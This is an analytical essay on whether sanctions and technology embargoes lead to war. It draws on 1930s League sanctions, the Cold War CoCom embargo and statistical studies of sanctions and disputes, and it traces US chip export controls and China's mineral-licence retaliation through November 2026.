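The dates mostly suggest that the plans for war came first. Hitler wrote in the 1920s about conquering land in eastern Europe. Japan and Italy invaded their neighbours before the League imposed sanctions on any great power, and Germany's synthetic fuel contract came almost two years before the sanctions on Italy. Besides, sanctions under Article 16 applied only to countries that went to war in breach of the covenant. A government that planned no invasion had little to fear from them, so the governments that prepared most thoroughly for a blockade were usually those that expected to fight.

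But the fear of blockade was older than the League. According to Farrell, General Ludendorff and his staff had concluded during the First World War that Germany needed territory in the east to protect itself from blockade. Japanese leaders saw what happened to Germany and decided that Japan needed a self-sufficient empire. Germans also could not be sure that giving in would bring relief, because the Allies had kept up the blockade for months after the fighting stopped. In these cases, the fear of a cutoff was one reason for wanting an empire and influenced where it should be.

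The evidence is weaker for the League's sanctions themselves. Hitler ordered the Four-Year Plan in the summer of 1936, just after the sanctions on Italy ended, and demanded that the army and the economy be ready for war within four years. Tooze does not think the timing was an accident. But Germany was also rearming as fast as it could and running short of foreign currency, and either could explain the plan. Nazi leaders also believed that Jews and Bolsheviks were organising an international campaign against Germany, so it is hard to see how the League could have reassured them.

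Mulder told Bashir that sanctions did not cause the Second World War, because "the aggressive impulse and desire for aggrandisement was already there". He claims only that they brought forward some of the clashes, including Japan's with the West. This seems about right. Without the League's threats, all three countries would probably still have gone to war, though perhaps later and with Italy less closely tied to Germany. The threats may also have given them more time to prepare than sudden sanctions would have. Broadberry and Harrison wrote in their earlier paper that economic warfare takes years to work, but the threat of it can quickly backfire.

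### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted the sale of strategic technology to the Soviet Union and its allies. They coordinated the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal committee in Paris whose members included most NATO countries and Japan. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a study in the Texas National Security Review, examines how well CoCom worked.

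CoCom banned arms and "dual-use" goods such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines, which have both civilian and military applications. American officials pressed for broader restrictions when the Korean War broke out in 1950. By the 1960s the members had settled on a narrow list of militarily important goods, and during the détente of the 1970s they asked for thousands of exceptions a year. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pushed for tighter rules again, even on personal computers sold in shops.

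#### Spies and smugglers

The Soviet Union responded by stealing technology it could not buy. In 1963 the KGB set up a department, Directorate T, to acquire Western technology. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents worked on this worldwide, some sixty of them from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that the Soviet Union had obtained about 75 percent of its militarily significant Western technology through the intelligence services.

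Some Western companies willingly sold restricted technology to the Soviet Union. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, supplied computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard. The shipyard used them to make propellers that made submarines quieter and harder for NATO to track. Toshiba Machine had previously turned the Soviet buyers down, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment.

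#### How much did it slow the Soviet Union?

Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the embargo probably helped preserve the West's technological lead, but that nobody can say how much it helped. An American defence official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and that Soviet acquisitions had cut it to four to six years by the mid-1980s. These estimates are hard to reconcile, and both came from a department that wanted strict controls.

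The Soviet Union's own economy probably held it back more than CoCom did. Soviet factory managers risked missing their quotas if they tried new technology, and by the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, the West had newer ones. In a chapter that Broadberry and Harrison summarise, Geloso and Ritschl find that the embargo had a small effect on the Soviet bloc's economies and that industrial espionage brought them only small gains. So without the embargo, the Soviet Union would probably still have lagged behind, and would still have spied to get the Western military technology that companies were not free to sell.

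#### Costs to the senders

American companies lost sales to European and Japanese competitors whose governments enforced the rules less strictly. The worst quarrel came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. The United States imposed sanctions and tried to make European companies obey them too, which threatened a pipeline that Western Europe was building with the Soviet Union. Margaret Thatcher complained that a friend had "deeply wounded" Britain. European governments told their companies to ignore the American order and fulfil their contracts.

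Lind and Mastanduno think such quarrels are hard to avoid because controls tend to grow. Officials struggle to separate civilian from military technology, presidents use export controls to punish conduct unrelated to their original purpose, and politicians do not want to look soft. A longer list of banned goods is harder to enforce and costs allied companies more, which gives them more reason to cheat. Lind and Mastanduno expect the same problems with China, which trades far more with America's allies than the Soviet Union did and is much better at using foreign technology. They also advise against creating a formal successor to CoCom, since countries such as South Korea might refuse to join if they had to choose sides.

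The embargo did not achieve everything its supporters wanted, but there is little sign that it backfired. The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival, as it would have without the embargo, and the embargo did not lead it to build a better computer industry.

### Why did CoCom not lead to war?

Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation for why the CoCom embargo did not lead to war. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the year the embargo began, and both sides soon had reason to avoid any war with each other. They stepped back from war over Berlin and Cuba, where much more was at stake than in the embargo. But if nuclear weapons prevented war, we can learn little from CoCom about how dangerous embargoes are, because the two sides would have stayed at peace under almost any trade policy. Nuclear weapons do not explain why the embargo never caused a military crisis, as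 the disputes over Berlin and Cuba did.

The Soviet Union had little to lose from the embargo, because it had never relied much on Western trade. It had built a largely closed economy before 1949 and traded mostly with its own allies afterwards. Lind and Mastanduno report that trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, made up at most 10 percent of the CoCom countries' trade. That figure explains why the West could sustain the embargo, but it does not measure how much the East needed the West. In terms of Copeland's theory, Soviet leaders never expected much from Western trade, so the embargo could not disappoint them as the oil cutoff disappointed Japan.

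The years after 1979 are a harder test, because détente had raised Soviet hopes of trade before the United States tried to restrict it. Soviet leaders did not respond with force against the West, but they also lost less than the United States intended, because the Europeans went ahead with the pipeline.

In the preventive-war model, a slow cutoff is more dangerous than a sudden one, so the West's slow and uneven tightening of the embargo does not explain why peace held. Whether the target expects to lose ground matters more, and for much of the Cold War the Soviet Union was gaining ground. If the Defense Department's estimates are roughly right, the American lead in microelectronics halved in ten years while the embargo was in force. A country that is catching up has no reason to start a preventive war, whereas Japan in 1941 was running out of oil and could calculate how many months it had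 left.

The Soviet Union also had its own oil, coal and iron ore, so its army could move and its factories could run without Western supplies. It lacked the knowledge to design and make advanced products, and conquest is a poor way to get that. An army can capture an oil field and start pumping, as Japan's did in the Indies. It would be far less likely to capture a working chip factory along with the suppliers and engineers the factory depends on, and a spy might steal the designs at a tiny fraction of the cost and risk. Smuggling and theft probably made the embargo safer as well as less effective, because they gave the Soviet Union a way to get what it wanted without fighting.

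Broadberry and Harrison would add that the West was ready to fight. They think sanctions are dangerous when the countries imposing them are visibly unprepared for war, as in the 1930s, because the target can then respond with force. For most of the Cold War, American troops and nuclear weapons were in Europe, so the Soviet Union, unlike Japan in 1941, could not hope to gain by attacking early.

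## What do statistical studies of sanctions and armed conflict find?

Historical cases can be found to support either side of the argument. Japan attacked four months after losing its oil, but the Soviet Union faced CoCom's export controls for four decades without attacking the states that imposed them. Political scientists have therefore also compared large numbers of sanctions. Most of their studies find that two states are more likely to clash militarily when one has sanctioned the other. But often the state that imposed the sanctions, or a third state, is the one that uses force, and much of the correlation may arise because hostile states tend both to sanction and to fight each other.

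### What the studies count

Most of these studies count militarised interstate disputes. The Correlates of War project, an academic database of conflicts, defines these as cases in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, short of war, which requires at least 1,000 battle deaths (*Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, 2023). Many disputes are much smaller. In *Rethinking Economic Sanction Success*, Petrescu (2010) gives the example of Russian troops stationed in Moldova taking part in military exercises in 1993. One of her more serious examples is a Nicaraguan coast guard vessel boarding four Honduran fishing boats and arresting their crews in 1995.

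Statistical studies usually treat a pair of states in a single year as one observation, so the United States and Cuba appear once for 1975 and again for 1976. For each observation, researchers record whether one state had sanctioned the other and whether a dispute began, along with trade, alliances, distance and relative strength. Some studies use "directed" pairs, which separate Cuba acting against the United States from the United States acting against Cuba, so that they can show which state moved first.

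Researchers draw their cases from a few large databases. The Threat and Imposition of Sanctions dataset (TIES) lists 1,412 threatened or imposed sanctions between 1945 and 2005. The Global Sanctions Data Base has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Each case is a political decision, which researchers convert into pairs of states. This can make the evidence look more plentiful than it is, because a single United Nations decision binds nearly every country and so can create many pairs. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, count 26 United Nations cases in 2023, which affected almost 3,000 pairs.

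### More disputes after sanctions

Drury and Park (2004), in *MIDs, Economic Sanctions, and Trade*, added sanctions to the standard statistical model for testing whether trade and democracy keep the peace. They wanted to know whether governments use sanctions in place of force or alongside it. According to Petrescu, they found that the two tend to occur together.

Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, studied the years 1948 to 1998 and found that military force was significantly more likely after a sanction, especially when the sender was a democracy. They argue that elected leaders want sanctions that do little economic harm to their own voters, and that the target may therefore conclude the sender will not fight. The target then holds out. But the leaders have committed themselves in public and would look weak if they backed down, so they escalate.

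*Signals or substitutes* (2016), a Stanford dissertation, supports part of this argument. It argues that leaders who are willing to fight can threaten force directly, so targets should doubt the resolve of leaders who start with sanctions. Venteicher (2009) takes a different view in *What Economic Sanctions Signal*. He points out that targets know every sender tries to keep its own costs down, so a sanction that costs the sender little tells them little. In his view, a government that cares a great deal about an issue tries threats first, then sanctions, then force. The sanction then comes before the fighting but need not have provoked it.

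Venteicher's figures also show how much the result depends on the comparison. Using TIES, he counted 639 sanctions between 1971 and 2000, of which 183, or 29 percent, were followed by a militarised dispute within about a year. His figures imply that a dispute began in fewer than one in a hundred of all the pair-years he studied. Most of this gap disappears once his model controls for distance, alliances, relative power, democracy and other differences between pairs.

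For 1990–2000, one of his models gives sanctions a coefficient of 0.262. If this is an ordinary logit coefficient, a sanction multiplied the odds of a dispute in the following year by

*e*^0.262 ≈ 1.3

The average pair had about 6.5 chances in 1,000 of a dispute in a given year, and a sanction would raise this to about 8.4. For 1971–89, the same model gives odds about 1.4 times as high with a sanction, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. The link is much stronger in pairs that include the United States, where the odds with a sanction were nearly four times as high in the earlier period and nearly three times as high in the later one.

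Venteicher concludes that the connection between sanctions and force became stronger after the Cold War, but his evidence is mixed. The effect after 1990 is larger in one of his two types of model and slightly smaller in the other. He also notes that the share of disputes preceded by sanctions rose from 10 to 40 percent. But governments were imposing about four times as many sanctions a year by then, which would produce such a rise even if sanctions and disputes were unrelated. Over the same period, the share of sanctions followed by a dispute fell from 47 to 21 percent.

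Venteicher found that disputes followed 22 percent of the sanctions that the sender had threatened beforehand and 36 percent of those it imposed without a threat. He suggests that a threat gives each government a chance to learn how determined the other is. He also says that the most determined senders may not bother with a threat, in which case the lack of warning would not itself have made disputes more likely.

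Later studies mostly agree that sanctions and disputes tend to occur together. *Economic Sanctions and Militarized Disputes* (2021) covers 1950 to 2005 and finds that the main sender and its target were more likely to militarise their disagreement. Kim's *Relationship between Economic Sanctions and Militarized Conflict Focusing on Reciprocal Causation* (2020) jointly estimates the effect of sanctions on fighting and of fighting on sanctions for 1945–2001, and finds that each makes the other more likely.

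*The Causality between Economic Sanctions and Militarized Conflict* (2023) uses worldwide totals of sanctions and disputes from 1945 to 2014 instead of data on pairs of states. It applies a Granger test, a test of whether past changes in one series help to predict another. More sanctions predicted more disputes, but only after the Cold War. More disputes predicted more sanctions during the Cold War and fewer afterwards. Worldwide totals are weak evidence about provocation, though, because the countries that fought may not have been the ones involved in the sanctions.

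The main exception among the early studies is by Morgan and Schwebach. According to Venteicher, they found in 1997 that sanctions made war slightly less likely, but chance alone would produce a result like this about one time in six. A large difference in military strength had a clearer effect. They argued that it reduces fighting because the weaker side usually gives way.

### Who starts the fighting?

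A country under sanctions may attack or be attacked. The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition attacked Iraqi forces the following January. Iraq had not gone to war to escape the sanctions. But in a study that records only whether sanctions preceded a dispute, this case looks much like that of Japan in 1941, when the country under sanctions attacked.

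Much of the evidence seems to concern cases like Iraq, in which the sender escalates. Peterson and Drury summarise the earlier research as showing that senders, particularly democratic ones, are more likely to use force against the countries they sanction. Venteicher's theory is also about senders that escalate. This work gives good reason to worry that sanctions can lead to war, but it does not show that cutting off supplies drives the target to attack.

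*Sanctioning violence* (Peterson and Drury, 2011) examined a different danger, that states with no part in the sanctions will attack the sanctioned country. In directed pairs of states from 1914 to 2000, a state was more likely to start a militarised dispute with a country that others had sanctioned. The effect was strongest when a large democracy had imposed the sanctions. Peterson and Drury argue that sanctions signal to other states that they can attack the target with less fear of disapproval. Sanctions may also weaken the target, which makes attacking it more tempting.

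The databases contain more direct evidence on economic retaliation. *Coercive Diplomacy and Economic Sanctions Reciprocity* (Peksen and Jeong, 2021) uses TIES to study when targets impose sanctions in return. Targets were more likely to do so if they were richer, less democratic or more dependent on trade with the sender. Dependent targets may retaliate more because they have more trade with the sender to restrict.

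Zeng and Dür's *Shock and Awe* cites earlier studies showing that sanctioned countries spend less on their armed forces in absolute terms, but argues that these countries may give the military a larger share of their resources in the short run. A government could do this and still end up with a weaker army, so a rising military share of the budget does not by itself show that denial has backfired.

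### Fewer disputes after sanctions

Using data from 1914 to 2001, Petrescu examined whether sanctioning states already in a militarised dispute kept them out of another during the next five years. About three-quarters of the states in her sample entered another dispute. Only thirty were sanctioned because of their part in a dispute.

Overall, sanctions had no statistically significant effect. But when the sender was a large country or a large international organisation, the target was 8 percent less likely to enter another dispute. Petrescu interprets this as deterrence, since the target has learned that fighting brings sanctions. The effect appeared only when the sender's economy was more than 100 times the size of the target's. Large falls in trade or aid that were not announced as sanctions made no difference, which suggests to her that punishment has to be public to deter.

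Her definition of a new dispute limits what her results can show. A later dispute counts only if it shares fewer than two participants with the first, so another clash between the same two countries would not count. If sanctions made a target more determined to fight its original enemy, her main results would not show it. They also combine disputes that the target started and disputes in which another country attacked it.

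Petrescu's result is hard to reconcile with Peterson and Drury's. If sanctions encourage outsiders to attack the target, the target should enter more disputes, other things being equal. Perhaps sanctions make targets more cautious and their enemies bolder, and the balance varies from case to case. Or the thirty sanctioned states may be too few and too unusual to support a general conclusion. Petrescu checked whether senders had picked the more peaceful countries to punish, and found that a recent history of disputes did not predict which countries were sanctioned. But with so few sanctions, that test could easily have missed a real difference.

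### Hostility can cause both

Suppose researchers have 10,000 observations of pairs of states, and sanctions have no effect on fighting. Hostile pairs have a 20 percent chance of a dispute each year and friendly pairs a 1 percent chance, with or without sanctions. The numbers below are made up.

| Relations | Sanctions in place? | Pair-years | Disputes | Share with a dispute |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
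| Hostile | Yes | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Hostile | No | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Friendly | Yes | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Friendly | No | 9,500 | 95 | 1% |
| All pairs | Yes | 300 | 41 | 13.7% |
| All pairs | No | 9,700 | 135 | 1.4% |

In the last two rows, disputes are ten times as likely with sanctions only because sanctions are more common between states that were likely to fight anyway. Comparing hostile pairs with other hostile pairs makes this clear.

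In practice, nobody can measure hostility this neatly. Researchers use past disputes, alliances and types of government as substitutes, but governments know things that no database records. A sender may impose sanctions because its spies report that the target is preparing to invade a neighbour. If the target then invades, the sanctions will seem to have come before the danger that prompted them.

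Measuring sanctions a year before the dispute, as Venteicher does, also doesn't help much, because hostility usually lasts longer than a year. Drezner's 1998 model of economic coercion implies that senders expecting frequent conflict will impose sanctions even when doing so hurts them too. If so, senders impose sanctions partly because they expect conflict, and a regression can make the sanctions look like the cause of that conflict.

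Kim's method addresses the possibility that fighting leads to sanctions, but a common cause of both is harder to deal with. To isolate the effect of sanctions, researchers need something that makes sanctions more likely but doesn't otherwise affect whether the states fight. A quarrel in the sender's legislature might qualify if it had nothing to do with the target. But most things that make a government impose sanctions also affect its relations with the target in other ways.

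Senders may also avoid sanctioning their most dangerous rivals, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than the estimates. But I think hostility that leads to both sanctions and conflict probably explains a good deal of the positive results, because the gap Venteicher finds shrinks so much when he adds even rough controls.

### Why the results say little about great powers

Many targets in these studies are much weaker than the senders. Felbermayr and colleagues report that the United States alone accounts for almost half of all sanctions cases in most years. In Petrescu's sample, the sender's economy was on average 563 times the size of the target's, though a few extreme cases such as Liberia raise that average. The American economy is less than twice the size of China's at market exchange rates, so even from Petrescu's results we would not expect American sanctions to deter China.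 The deterrent effect she finds is also stronger when she excludes disputes connected with the two world wars, including those in which Germany and Japan were sanctioned.

Samples full of weak targets may understate the risk that a sanctioned great power will attack, because small, poor countries usually cannot attack the country that sanctioned them. These samples may also overstate the risk that the sender will attack. The United States could attack Iraq in 1991 without risking its own destruction, which would not be true of an attack on a nuclear power.

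The sanctions also differ from a technology cutoff. Felbermayr and his co-authors report that about 80 percent of sanctions regimes in 2023 did not target trade and relied on measures such as travel bans and financial restrictions. The most common stated aim was to defend human rights. The database has no detail on individual products, so researchers cannot use it to distinguish a ban on advanced chips from a ban on timber.

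Mild and severe sanctions may have opposite effects. McCormack and Pascoe warn that overly severe sanctions can provoke an attack, but according to *Sanctions, Aid, and Conflict*, they also think that moderate ones can prevent war by slowing a dangerous shift in power. They argued in 2017 that the sanctions of 2014 had probably stopped Russia from going further into Ukraine. Russia's full invasion in 2022 shows that any such restraint did not last, but it does not refute their general argument. If they are right, a study that records only whether a sanction existed may find a small average effect that describes neither mild nor severe sanctions.

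There are also very few nuclear powers, and they have hardly ever fought wars with each other. Even a long peace between them reveals less than it seems to. Suppose that the CoCom embargo had created a 1 percent chance of war every year. The probability of getting through its 45 years without a war would still have been

0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 0.64

A policy with a 36 percent chance of causing a nuclear war would probably have left the same peaceful record. Counting minor disputes gives researchers more data, but a government willing to board a fishing boat over a quarrel may behave very differently when the next step could be a nuclear exchange.

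## How has China retaliated against the chip controls?

The American restrictions on AI chips are a technology cutoff between two nuclear powers, a kind of case missing from the statistical studies. So far China has retaliated with economic measures, mainly export bans and licence requirements for minerals that American industry needs. Some of these measures won concessions in 2025, but the most effective were responses to tariffs, not chip rules.

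The table lists the main steps by the date on which each government announced them.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Requires licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the tools to make them | |
| 21 May 2023 | | Tells operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips |
| 3 July 2023 | | Requires export licences for gallium and germanium |
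| 17 October 2023 | Extends the controls to less powerful chips and to Chinese-owned companies abroad | |
| 20 October 2023 | | Requires export licences for more kinds of graphite |
| 2 December 2024 | Restricts high-speed memory and more chipmaking tools, and blacklists 140 companies | |
| 3 December 2024 | | Bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States |
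| 2–4 April 2025 | Announces tariffs on nearly all its trading partners | Requires export licences for seven rare earths |
| Mid-April 2025 | Requires licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China | |
| July 2025 | Lets Nvidia sell the H20 again | |
| 29 September 2025 | Extends its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies | |
| 9 October 2025 | | Adds five rare earths, and covers foreign goods that contain Chinese ones |
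| 30 October 2025 | Agrees at Busan to suspend the subsidiaries rule and cut tariffs | Agrees at Busan to suspend the October controls; suspends the minerals ban in November |
| January 2026 | Begins case-by-case review of H200 sales | |
| July–August 2026 | Restricts foreign-made robots | Tightens controls on drone exports to the United States |
| 16–17 November 2026 | Restricts the renting of AI chips abroad | Threatens countermeasures |
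| 24–25 November 2026 | Plans a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods | Extends its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027 |
| 30 November 2026 | Warns American companies about doing business in China | Requires export licences for certain robots |

### What the two governments said they were doing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes the chip rules, said in October 2022 that it wanted to keep China from using advanced chips for weapons and human rights abuses. In October 2023 it said it was closing loopholes, because Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just under the original limits. In December 2024 it said it aimed to limit China's ability to make its own advanced chips for weapons and military AI. BIS (2026) presented the November 2026 rule as another measure against evasion, this time through data centres in third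 countries.

All of these are forms of denial, because BIS named nothing China could do to get the chips back. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes a broader aim of limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for leading AI models, civilian as well as military. A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson similarly calls the newest rule an attempt to suppress China's AI development in Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026).

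When the United States relaxed the controls, it gave commercial and diplomatic reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters in July 2025 that the administration had put the H20 "in the trade deal with the magnets", meaning magnets made from Chinese rare earths. President Trump said that selling the H200, a much better chip, would support American jobs and preserve the American lead in AI. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the January 2026 rule required exporters to show that these sales would not disadvantage American customers.

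China usually cites national security, whatever it is responding to, so the timing of its measures is often the best evidence of its motives. It banned mineral exports in December 2024, the day after the American rule, which leaves little doubt that the ban was retaliation. Its motives for earlier steps are less clear. China opened its investigation of Micron on the day that Japan announced controls on chipmaking tools, and announced the gallium and germanium licences three days after the Netherlands published rules for ASML's machines. The United States had pressed both countries to act, so China may have been aiming at the whole coalition.

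### How mineral licences work as leverage

A Chinese company that wants to export a controlled mineral has to tell the Commerce Ministry who will use it and for what. The ministry can then approve, refuse or delay the application. It can keep a civilian factory supplied while refusing a missile maker, and it can speed up approvals when negotiations go well. It also learns from these applications which foreign companies depend on which materials. Roosevelt wanted similar control over Japan's oil in 1941, but a committee of his own officials turned his quota into a cutoff.

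China's leverage depends on how much of the supply it controls. According to US Geological Survey estimates for 2025, quoted in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China produced 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony. It was also the leading producer of germanium. Antimony buyers therefore have alternatives, and even a near-monopoly may give China little political leverage if the buyer can cope with the loss. The Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, a tiny part of its output. After China imposed its ban that December, antimony kept reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico, and the United States left its chip rules in place.

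The rare earth export licences that China introduced in April 2025 did far more damage. China does roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare earth refining and magnet making, and the magnets go into car motors, aircraft and missiles. Its magnet exports in May 2025 were 74 percent lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for a week. This fits Copeland's comparison of critical inputs to petrol, since magnets are a very small part of the cost of a car but a shortage of them can stop production.

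In late May the United States told makers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. It withdrew the order in early July, after China agreed at talks in London to approve rare earth exports faster. Later that month it allowed H20 sales again. China had imposed its rare earth controls in response to tariffs, but it used them to win concessions on chips. Without the tariffs, the United States might have kept more of its chip controls.

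### The clash of October 2025

On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. The stated purpose was to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. The rule covered thousands more firms, many of which had nothing to do with AI.

China responded on 9 October with its broadest controls so far. It added five rare earths to the seven it already controlled. From 1 December, foreign companies would also need Chinese permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value. Chinese officials would review applications connected with advanced chips case by case. The United States had long applied its export controls to foreign goods with American content, and China was now claiming a similar power.

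Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff from 1 November and controls on critical software. Instead, he and President Xi Jinping reached a truce on 30 October in Busan, South Korea. The United States halved a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl and suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year. China suspended its October controls for a year and promised to buy American soybeans. In November it also suspended the minerals ban of December 2024.

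Both countries kept many of their restrictions in place, including the American chip rules of 2022 to 2024 and China's rare earth licensing requirements of April 2025. China also kept its ban on selling dual-use goods to American military users, as Global Times (2026) notes in its report on the latest extension.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit part of the bargain, in which the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing. American officials complained repeatedly that rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly, and China objected to restrictions by the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, on products such as drones and internet routers. On 5 August 2026 China tightened controls on drone exports to the United States, barred six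 American organisations from doing business in China and opened a security review of imported printers. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson calling the measures "overall restrained".

Trump and Xi still held a summit in May 2026 and met again in Washington in September. Before the September meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce, due to end on 10 November, would run until 10 January 2027 (ChinaTechNews, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). The September talks produced plans for tariff cuts and a dialogue on AI. But analysts quoted in Li's *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (2026) still counted advanced chips and rare earths among the unresolved disputes.

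### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The October 2023 controls barred American suppliers from shipping advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. They did not expressly bar a data centre in Malaysia from buying the chips and renting their computing power to a Chinese company, so the chips went in large numbers to Southeast Asia (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

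American officials may have left this route open deliberately. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, suggested in May that leaving it open let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept business for American firms and preserved leverage.

BIS released the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies substantial computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 760 H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. The rule also requires licences for shipments of AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except those to American companies. Chinese companies may still rent chips to run systems that recommend videos or products,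 and they may still rent from data centres in the United States, so the American government still has some of the leverage that Carnegie described.

#### How much computing power is at stake

Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting data centres overseas and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. According to ServerNews, the forecast was that China's total would grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, and the rented part from 1 million to 2.8 million.

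If the rule stopped all of the rentals and China found no replacement, China would have the equivalent of 6 million H100s in 2027, and its computing power would grow by about 30 percent instead of 91 percent. This estimate is an upper limit on the damage, because officials will grant some licences and Chinese companies will find ways around the rule.

ChinaTalk estimates rented chips' share of China's AI computing power in November 2026 at about a fifth, close to the 22 percent that the Institute for Progress figures imply for the year. The share is a third if one counts only the large clusters that can train the most advanced models. ChinaTalk calculates that each tenth of the rented computing power that the rule stops will put China's supply of computing power for such models a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028.

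Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research group, used indictments and press investigations to estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. Seven percent of the Institute for Progress forecast is about 620,000 two years later. If Epoch is right and smuggling continued, the 7 percent looks low.

#### A threat, then an extension

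China's Commerce Ministry responded on 17 November, a few days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen. It expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and said that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. It also said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents.

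China had good reason to regard the rule as new. The United States presented it as closing a loophole, which would not break a promise to avoid new restrictions. BIS claims that the rentals had been illegal since 2023, but that is hard to accept given its earlier position. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power as a service was outside its export rules. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over such rentals, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

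China could also have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the minerals ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027.

China delayed even though the American rule was doing harm. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related data centres on hold (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). But China did not yet know how strictly the United States would enforce the rule. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it to issue the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, similarly said in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* that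 American agencies had "different practices" and that China was being patient while they decided what to do.

Trump had also just given China some reassurance. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known opponent of the chip controls, had resigned earlier in November during a scandal, and Trump pressed the company to bring him back. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, hours before China announced the extension. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks China had probably already planned the extension but may have announced it early to send Trump a message. Xi also has a domestic reason to want calm, because the Communist Party holds a major leadership congress in 2027.

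#### After the extension

On 25 November the United States announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, and China said it reserved the right to respond. Martin reports in *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* that the tariff level was in line with the countries' earlier agreement, though it could double if the talks collapse.

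On 30 November China announced that certain legged robots and their parts would need export licences from 29 December. There is little evidence that these controls are the countermeasures it had threatened two weeks before. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gives military uses and non-proliferation as the reasons and does not mention chips. The controls apply to exports to every country. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls them tit-for-tat for America's July restrictions on foreign robots. The Chinese controls will also hurt Chinese companies, which shipped 97 percent of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026.

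The same day, the United States warned its companies about decrees China had issued that year. According to Martin, the decrees allow officials to seize the Chinese assets of multinationals that comply with certain foreign export controls. A company that obeys American chip rules could now be punished for it in China. China says the decrees are defensive and do not target any country.

As of early December, China has not announced any measure that it describes as a response to the rental rule. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The truce runs out on 10 January and the minerals suspension on 27 January. Data centres that already rent chips to Chinese companies have until 17 February, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. China will therefore have to decide about its minerals ban three weeks before the licence deadline.

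### Bargaining or a spiral?

The record supports two readings. One is that China retaliates to bargain, imposing penalties, offering to lift them and stopping when it gets something in return. The other is that each side's attempt to protect itself gives the other a reason to go further, and truces only slow the escalation.

The concessions of 2025 are the best evidence of bargaining. The United States again allowed sales of design software and the H20 chip and suspended the subsidiaries rule, each time in connection with talks about minerals. China suspended its harshest controls in return. Bargaining would also explain its restraint in November 2026, because a ban it can restore at any time gives China more leverage in negotiations than one it has already imposed. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China retains "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American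 move goes further.

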